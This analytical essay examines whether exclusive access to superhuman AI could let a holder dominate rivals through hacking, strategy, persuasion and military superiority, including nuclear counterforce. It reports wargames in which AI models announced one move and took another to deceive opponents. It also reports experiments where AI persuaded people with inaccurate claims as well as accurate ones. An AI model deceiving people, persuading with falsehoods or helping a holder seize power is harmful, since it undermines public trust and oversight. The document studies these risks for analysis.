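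Defenders are often slow to fix flaws they know about. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting. Hackers published the agency's tool in April, and in May, two months after the patch, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, but many companies still fail to keep their systems up to date, according to a minister's speech covered in Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*.

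WannaCry is also a warning to the holder, since the agency lost control of a tool it had meant to keep for itself.

A simultaneous attack avoids much of the problem, because defenders have no time to learn from the first victims. AI makes such an attack cheaper. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. But if a plan depends on 20 separate break-ins that each have a 90 per cent chance of success, all 20 succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, that rises to about 82 per cent. A flaw that all the targets share would improve the odds, but a single patch could then ruin the whole plan.

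Nobody knows which of these effects will be stronger. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI, says that the balance between offence and defence depends on unresolved technical questions about AI, and that how AI spreads will determine how fast an advantage erodes. An advantage that erodes slowly might last long enough for a holder that needs only a few months of superiority to carry out a single coordinated attack, but permanent control would require staying ahead of every defender indefinitely.

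### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders have an advantage over outsiders because they can give an AI their source code and let it search without having to hide. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own systems, every model found something worth fixing.

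Defenders may not need the best model. The British government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when they run inside well-designed software. This weakens the case for a lasting monopoly, because a defender with a slightly older model could remove many of the flaws the holder depends on. But scanning code is only part of hacking, and the models differed enormously on Zero Energy, where they had to combine what they learned from several systems and build their own tools.

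Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. Somebody has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. The British government wants AI that can find and repair flaws "at machine speed", but its security minister, Dan Jarvis, called this a "generational endeavour". Old industrial equipment may have no patch, so its owners would have to replace it or take it offline.

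Glasswing and Daybreak give some defenders an early start on this work. Forethought recommends going further and using powerful cyber AI to secure governments, AI projects and essential infrastructure before anyone deploys it widely. But whoever holds the AI decides who gets help. A company that wanted to protect everyone would report the flaws its model found, as OpenAI and Irregular did with Astra's, while a holder that wanted to rule would keep the most useful ones secret and not help its intended victims.

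Even well-meant restrictions can leave defenders worse off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work. Governments can restrict access too. In September 2026 Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until American testing was complete, though Britain later secured continued access. A country that relies on someone else's AI to find weaknesses in its own systems could lose that help when it needs it most.

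### Hacking and submission

No well-known cyber operation has forced one state into lasting submission to another. The most famous act of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Iran replaced the machines and expanded its enrichment programme, then accepted limits on it in 2015 after years of sanctions and negotiation. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. Operators restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand, and Ukraine continued to resist Russia.

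Cyberattacks can still do serious harm over time. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, and that most were attacks by hostile states. Jarvis said these states had decided "to quietly hollow us out" instead of confronting Britain directly. Such attacks could leave a country poorer and weaker, but they have not given the attackers control of its government.

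These cases are imperfect evidence about superhuman AI. None of the attackers had anything like a monopoly on hacking, and they mostly wanted to cause delay or damage, not force a surrender. A government that gave in to a secret threat would also have strong reason to hide it.

Hacking makes a poor threat because the attacker has to show what it can do to be believed, and a specific demonstration helps the victim find and fix the flaw. An army, by contrast, can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous. This problem would be smaller for a holder of superhuman AI than for any past attacker, because a holder with a large supply of flaws could demonstrate one and keep the rest secret. The victim could still disconnect its most important systems and run them by hand, though this would be very disruptive, or retaliate with conventional weapons. The holder would probably also need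 some form of power other than hacking to make the victim obey.

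## Strategic planning and persuasion

Hacking alone is unlikely to make a rival obey, so a holder would have to combine it with money, trade, alliances and force, and decide how and in what order to use them. If superhuman AI gave better advice on those decisions, the holder could use all its other power more effectively. The holder might also need less force if the AI could persuade people.

### What a strategist does

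Planning a strategy involves at least six kinds of work. Extra intelligence helps with all of them, but each has a limit that thinking can't remove.

| Part of the work | What more thinking can do | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read everything available and infer what is missing | Some facts leave no trace |
| Forecasting | Weigh more evidence and correct for bias | Some events depend on chance |
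| Modelling opponents | Work out what each rival wants and expects | Rivals hide their aims, or haven't decided |
| Generating options | Compare thousands of offers and sequences | The holder needs the means to carry them out |
| Coordinating execution | Keep many teams consistent and spot trouble early | Votes, deliveries and construction take time |
| Learning from results | Find patterns in past decisions | Nobody sees what another choice would have led to |

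Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets from social ones. A technological secret, such as how to build a weapon, is a fact about the physical world, so a clever enough outsider can discover it without spying. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but other people invented it too. A social secret, such as what ministers said about their war plans, depends on people. An AI might guess it from the ministers' past behavior, but it can't discover a decision they haven't made.

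Pruet and colleagues also explain how a small advantage in planning could suddenly matter a great deal. They measure planning by depth, which is how many decisions ahead a system can reliably judge consequences. Some offers are traps that look attractive unless you plan beyond a certain depth. A country might accept cheap computing power this year, move its ministries onto it next year, and find in the third year that it can't risk a quarrel with the supplier. If the catch appears four decisions ahead and the country's advisers can see only three, they will recommend the deal, though looking one decision further would reveal the catch. But the holder can set such traps only where events are predictable that far ahead.

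### A year of negotiations with three rivals

Suppose the holder wants equipment from three countries, A, B and C, whose advisers are less capable than its own. If all three hold out together, the holder will have to pay each $80 billion, or $240 billion in total. Once one sells, the holder's need is less urgent, and the other two will each accept anything above $40 billion.

The holder's AI estimates these figures from trade records and the countries' past behaviour. It also works out that A trusts the others least. The holder offers A $81 billion if it signs immediately. B and C then accept $41 billion each because they have no better alternative. The holder pays $163 billion instead of $240 billion, and each country takes the best deal open to it at the time.

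Most of the six parts contribute to this result. If the AI had misread A and offered $75 billion, A might have refused and warned the others. But the rivals could protect themselves without an equally good AI by agreeing in advance that any price the holder offers one of them must go to all three. The offer to A would then cost the holder $243 billion, and the holder would gain nothing by dividing the rivals. The agreement works only if the rivals trust one another to keep it, so the holder would try to weaken that trust.

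Chance also limits the value of the advice. Suppose the plan depends on three judgements (A's price, the timing and the wording) and three events that the holder doesn't control (an election in B, a vote in C's parliament, and nobody leaking the plan). If human advisers get each judgement right 80 per cent of the time, and each event goes well 85 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 31 per cent of the time. An AI that got each judgement right 98 per cent of the time would raise this to 58 per cent, and a perfect adviser would raise it only to 61 per cent. Preparing a fallback for each event could improve the odds further, though a fallback usually takes more resources or achieves less. C's parliament would also still decide when to vote, which gives the three countries time to exchange information.

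### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best evidence on current AI. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a platform where people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

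In spring 2026 Metaculus ran a more careful comparison, pitting the pooled forecasts of ten leading bots against those of ten professionals on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier they had scored −20. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of prediction. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how well they would do now.

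AI forecasters do well partly because they are fast. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long.

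Better forecasting can help planners see further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at judging events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. If superhuman AI brought another fivefold improvement, it could judge events about four years ahead equally well. That much improvement may not be possible. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and politics may have similar limits.

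A tournament also differs from statecraft. In a tournament, someone else chooses the questions, the answers arrive within months, and the forecaster isn't trying to change the outcome. A government mostly wants to know what will happen if it does one thing instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. In 2026 experts thought AI still answered them less well than the best people.

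Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose governments make most of their threats in disputes where the other side cares deeply and resists hardest. A forecaster who learned from past disputes would expect resistance when a government makes a threat, but the threat might still have helped. To find its effect, the forecaster has to compare disputes that differ only in whether the government made a threat. AI could consider far more combinations of circumstances than a person could, and at least one company tries this, but no study shows how well it works. The institute is using a computer strategy game to find out, because researchers can replay the same position and change one decision.

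The plan of a holder of exclusive access depends entirely on how long its lead will last, so errors in forecasting AI progress matter particularly to it. Astral Codex Ten notes that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated this progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical questions, that year.

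So far, anyone can get most of this forecasting ability. Jeffrey Liang, the developer of the winning Metaculus bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another startup, Mantic, has already worked for the British government, and that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. An exclusive advantage in forecasting would require either much better models or information that nobody else had.

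### Wargames and long projects

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested AI models against opponents that could deceive them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

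The models used reputation skilfully. At low stakes Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had said. In games without a deadline it predicted its opponents most accurately and won every time. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline because opponents learned that it would hold back. With a deadline it won six out of eight. In one it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign that its opponent had not predicted. (The game's random accidents turned this into all-out war.)

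The models were much worse at making peace. Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. In the negotiation example, the holder saved $77 billion by offering one country slightly more than that country could have got by holding out, an offer that an adviser who treats every concession as a defeat would never suggest.

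These games are weak evidence about superhuman strategy. The players were well behind the best models of late 2026 and faced only each other, and 86 per cent of the games ended in a knockout, though real crises rarely end that way. The games show that AI can plan a deception over many turns, but not whether it would outwit an experienced diplomat.

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why better tests are hard to build. Unlike players in a game, negotiators can change the rules or abolish the institution that enforces them. Governments hide their goals, so testers often can't tell whether a model has inferred them correctly. People also disagree about what counts as success, since a treaty that improves security may make a leader lose the next election. After screening nearly 80,000 papers and other records, Pozniak and Sania found only 12 papers that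 tested AI on foreign policy. They recommend testing smaller tasks separately and leaving people to combine the results, but such tests would reveal little about an AI that runs the whole strategy.

Evidence on how well AI can run a business or another long project comes mostly from work with a clear score. FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, used its AI to bet on a prediction market and made about 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and early September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical user could expect. Large bets also move the price against the trader.

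Projects that lack regular feedback on progress still need people. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August 2026, but no area of that research ran without human involvement. OpenAI's models worked alone for many hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, but they could tell at each stage whether they had got in. A government may wait years to find out whether an alliance was a good idea, and it never learns how the alternative would have turned out.

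### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because researchers have compared AI directly with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

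The researchers tried to help their human experts do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
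|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

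The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The difference is large, but the decision cost donors very little.

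The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

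If this explanation is right, a much more intelligent model might not be much more persuasive. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect by about 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted effects against claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of claims adds about the same amount to the effect. Going from 12 to 37 is a little over one and a half doublings, so another doubling, to 74 claims, would add less than 3 points and give the reader a lot more to read. A superhuman persuader could still find another method, but these experiments show no sign of one.

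### Swaying a public

The persuasive effects mostly faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

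A campaign also has to get people to take part, which is much harder than producing the messages. Six AI replies come to about 1,800 words, which would cost roughly 10 cents at the price Anthropic charged for Mythos 5.2. But the campaign would need millions of people to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger, and the participants in these experiments had agreed to do it for pay. Platforms can also block automated accounts. If the holder's AI had one such conversation with a tenth of the population, the shift in average national opinion would be about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly hold AI conversations with voters already, which shows that they find the method promising but doesn't show that it changes elections.

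Timing could partly offset the fading. A holder that needs a majority on one day can concentrate its effort in the week before, and a shift of a point or two might decide a close vote. The holder could also repeat the conversations, though nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

The supplier of a popular chatbot can reach people more easily because they come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and that whoever builds the models can decide which positions the chatbots promote. This would give the supplier influence even if every political party could use the same AI. But the supplier would have to sell the model widely, and its rivals could then test it for bias and publish what they found.

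### Swaying a few officials

An actor with exclusive access to superhuman AI may not need to persuade the public. Shifting the result of an election with 50 million voters by one percentage point requires moving half a million votes, while reversing a committee's five-to-four decision requires persuading only one member of the majority. The actor can study that person for months and write arguments specifically for them.

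A single source can mislead a government. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Those claims came largely from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made them up. But the officials who relied on him already suspected Iraq of having biological weapons, so his claims mostly reinforced their existing suspicion.

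The Hackenburg experiments did not include ministers or generals. The closest evidence on how they might respond is that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. Unlike the participants, officials have staff who check claims, colleagues they have trusted for years, and careers that depend on the decision. They also tend to settle important matters face to face, and the experiments tested only text between strangers.

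An official is easier to influence if he has asked for the advice. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments may come to rely on the same few AI suppliers, and so make the same mistakes. If the holder were one of those suppliers, it would be advising its own rivals. Governments that saw the danger could build their own systems or use an open-weight model, but they would get worse advice for as long as the holder kept its lead.

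### Does better advice compound?

The case for ranking strategy above other skills is that its benefits compound. A new drug makes money, but better advice helps the holder decide how to invest that money, which allies to buy and what research to fund next. If better decisions let the holder gain 10 per cent on its rivals every three months, its relative strength would roughly double in two years and rise almost sevenfold in five.

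This works only if the holder keeps renewing its advantage. If rivals learn enough to halve the gain every three months, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the holder's total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Rivals can learn by copying the holder's decisions, even if they can't copy its AI, and by buying the best AI on the market. To keep getting better advice than they do, the holder has to improve its AI faster than they improve theirs, so the compounding depends on its research lead.

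Good advice also has no effect until people act on it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared an institution that can't absorb the technology to a person at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Leaders may also reject advice they understand. In summer 1941, a Japanese government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Ministers heard the result in August, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

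AI could remove part of this obstacle. Telling the Future notes that leaders often can't decide what to do from a bare probability. An AI can explain its reasons and answer questions about the alternatives. It could also do much of the staff work, so that fewer people have to understand the plan or agree with it. This helps within the holder's own organisation, but the plan may still depend on foreign parliaments, suppliers and soldiers, who don't take the holder's orders.

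Intelligence has often failed to produce power even when people acted on it. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund whose partners included two Nobel prize-winning economists, lost more than $4 billion in a few months of 1998. Other firms had copied its trades, and its losses grew as they all tried to sell at once. Pimpale similarly argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a brilliant new weapon design may not work in the field or suit the forces that have to use it. In Payne's wargames, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. It lost because it had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2, which then stopped showing any.

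These examples involve small differences in intelligence, though. The fund's partners were perhaps a little cleverer than other traders, and a fund whose adviser could foresee how those traders would react might have survived the same crisis. Clever people have also usually lacked armies and money, whereas a government that held superhuman AI would start with both. History is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't bring power, but much weaker evidence about what a large advantage in intelligence would add to a state that is already strong.

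Rivals could also protect themselves by refusing to negotiate, or by accepting only simple agreements that their own experts can check. A government that knows it is facing a superhuman negotiator has good reason to suspect any offer that looks attractive. The public may be less cautious, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

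But a rival that refuses every offer gives up real benefits, because the holder can, without deception, offer cheap medicines, electricity or protection that leave the rival better off by its own calculations. A government that refuses will watch its neighbours accept and grow richer. As the example of A, B and C showed, a series of deals that each country is right to accept can leave all of them weaker. Pimpale even counts an enforceable treaty as a possible route to decisive advantage. If countries ran a single AI project together and punished any that left, the project's leaders could dominate without fighting.

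Such deals are difficult because the rival has to believe the holder will keep its promises after becoming much stronger. The holder can pay in advance, or build its factories on the rival's territory, where the rival could seize them. These guarantees work while the rival still has some power to enforce them. A rival that expected to lose that power would ask for permanent protection before agreeing to a deal, and that protection would limit what the holder could do to it.

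## Military superiority and the problem of nuclear retaliation

If deals and persuasion fail, the holder needs armed force. A research lead gives it weapon designs, but it must still test the weapons, build them in quantity and train soldiers to use them. AI shortens some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software and paperwork | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
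| Testing | Simulations, and choosing which tests to run | Building prototypes, test flights, sea trials |
| Production | Planning the production line, finding faults | Factories, machine tools and materials |
| Training | Instruction and simulators | Exercises in which units learn to work together |
| Deployment | Planning routes and supplies | Ships, rocket launches, bases, allies' permission |

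A hypothetical interceptor missile would normally need five years of design, three of testing, three of production and one of training and deployment. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes seven and a half years instead of twelve. If AI also halves the time for testing and production, the programme takes four and a half years.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike in 2 to 5 years. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would reach the leader's starting level of AI with 17 to 53 months of the buildup still to go. The plan therefore depends on the lead growing during that time, which Pimpale thinks it would.

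Software escapes most of these delays, because an army can load a better program for reading satellite images onto equipment it already has.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, because office work accounts for so much of the price of aerospace equipment. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require large savings in manufacturing. Pimpale expects some, because office work makes components expensive too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only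 a few thousand. But star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers sell so few, and a country that ordered hundreds of thousands would greatly reduce the design cost per unit even without AI.

Armed forces also have to learn how to use new technology. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the US Senate that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. His testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He allows for a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate in kind. But he also describes slower changes that would favour whoever adapts best, such as AI making it easier to hide forces or to find them.

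### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome such delays. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. It would be as if an army went from horses and rifles to tanks within a couple of years, then to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons. Robot factories would also produce billions of drones.

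Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth, and concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

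At ten times the normal speed of progress, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to 20 or 30 years at the normal speed, as in Kokotajlo's argument for a slow route. A six-month lead would be equivalent to only five years. For a six-month lead to match the one in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, and the new weapons would have to reach the troops within those six months.

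Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough, but for a different reason, and he makes the claim more tentatively. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond human level. The side with the lead might then win with weapons it could make quickly, such as hacking tools that shut down an enemy's forces, a small swarm of drones that threatens every enemy leader, or a new biological weapon.

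The Gulf War shows how much technology can do in battle, but not how quickly a research lead can produce that technology. The coalition had its weapons before Iraq invaded Kuwait, its crews had trained on them for years, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. US Marines in much older tanks also broke through with light losses, so training and Iraqi mistakes must have mattered too. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after the defeat. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether better technology can protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation.

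Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to work against nuclear powers as well. Better sensors would find their submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage their missiles, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as an example of good missile defence, saying that Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. More than half of these were actually slow drones. Even at that interception rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through and could destroy three cities.

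### What a disarming strike has to do

Nuclear deterrence was central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would probably not take this ability away. They explained why in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Pimpale makes the best case on the other side. Both accounts imply that an attacker would have to do the following almost simultaneously:

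- sink every missile submarine at sea;
- destroy every missile launcher mounted on a truck;
- hit the missiles in silos before anyone can fire them;
- disable the rival's command network, or at least slow it down;
- intercept whatever survives.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale imagines a dense constellation of radar satellites that search for surface wakes, lasers that reach as far as 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow each submarine once the satellites have found it.

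Pruet and colleagues illustrate how quickly AI-accelerated research could overtake military planning. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to last for decades. If AI made the science of undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, then before the twelfth submarine's first patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired.

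Winter-Levy thinks the physics is too difficult for AI to make the search for submarines reliable. Underwater drones have little endurance and struggle to communicate secretly over long distances. The hunter would also need sensors in waters the rival patrols, where the rival could jam them or confuse them with recordings of submarines. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But if research speeds up tenfold, 20 years of progress would take two. Submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean.

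AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can read, and the AI only has to narrow each launcher's location to an area small enough for the attacker to cover with warheads. But the defender can respond cheaply with nets over roads, dummy trucks, and launchers that drive faster. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may do more for deception than for detection, acting as a "fog of war machine".

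Pimpale's most worrying argument is that a surprise attack could avoid much of this work. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are easy to hit, and have only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would have to find those few submarines and hit everything else quickly. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, but he estimates that leaders need more than 15 to assess a warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, cutting expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader more willing to fire them.

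But this plan needs both surprise and an enormous building programme. Rivals would notice tens of thousands of new interceptors in orbit, and they could move their launchers out of garrison and send more submarines to sea long before the system was complete. Pimpale suggests that a country could disguise orbital weapons, for example as a data centre in space, though one spy could expose the plan. Better software for reading existing satellite data would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy agrees that rivals might not learn of such a breakthrough in time to respond.

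Command networks seem the obvious target for superhuman hackers, and Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems. Nuclear states use several kinds of software, keep some non-digital equipment, and have bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Killing or threatening the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Hacking might therefore be most useful for delaying a response while other weapons carried out the destruction.

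### Two hundred warheads

If a rival has 200 warheads, a first strike that destroys 90 per cent of them leaves 20. Missile defence that stops 90 per cent of those would let an expected two through, assuming the two layers work independently. To reduce the expected number to one, the layers would have to stop 99.5 per cent of the warheads together, or about 93 per cent each.

Even when the expected loss is one, there is a good chance of losing more. The table's last column assumes that the warheads' fates are independent of each other.

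| Share of warheads stopped | Expected number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

How much nuclear retaliation a country would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists of deterrence think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would make any victory meaningless. American policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A dictator who cared little about his own population might accept losses that would deter an elected government.

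Missile defence has to stop the warheads that survive the first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 per cent, if the misses were independent. If 20 warheads survived the first strike, 80 interceptors would bring the expected number of warheads getting through below one. That is less than twice what the United States already has. But warheads travel with decoys, and if each warhead had ten decoys that the holder couldn't tell apart from it, the holder would need 880 interceptors.

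For most of the nuclear age, missiles have been cheaper than the means of stopping them. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, he argues, defence would become cheaper than attack, and a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. These would cost $10 billion, far less than the roughly $3.5 trillion over 20 years that Winter-Levy mentions for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles.

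The comparison leaves out that satellites keep moving, so most are out of reach of any particular launch. If one interceptor in a hundred is within range at the right moment, each available shot again costs $10 million. The holder might still be rich enough to pay, but a rival could add missiles more cheaply than the holder could match them. A rival could also avoid missile defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and any nuclear state could try to smuggle a bomb into a port.

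### When everything fails together

In practice, warheads survive in groups, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. If a rival has six submarines at sea and the holder has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one in time, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one escapes with all its missiles. The holder would destroy 95 per cent of the warheads on average, but in any single attack either none would survive or at least one submarine's full load would.

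A single error could also defeat both layers. If the same satellites guide the first strike and the interceptors, a deception that works against one may work against the other. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure that lets all 200 warheads through, and that otherwise two get through. The expected number getting through rises from 2 to 11.9. Even if the system stopped every warhead the rest of the time, the chance of total failure would have to stay below one in 200 to keep the expected number below one.

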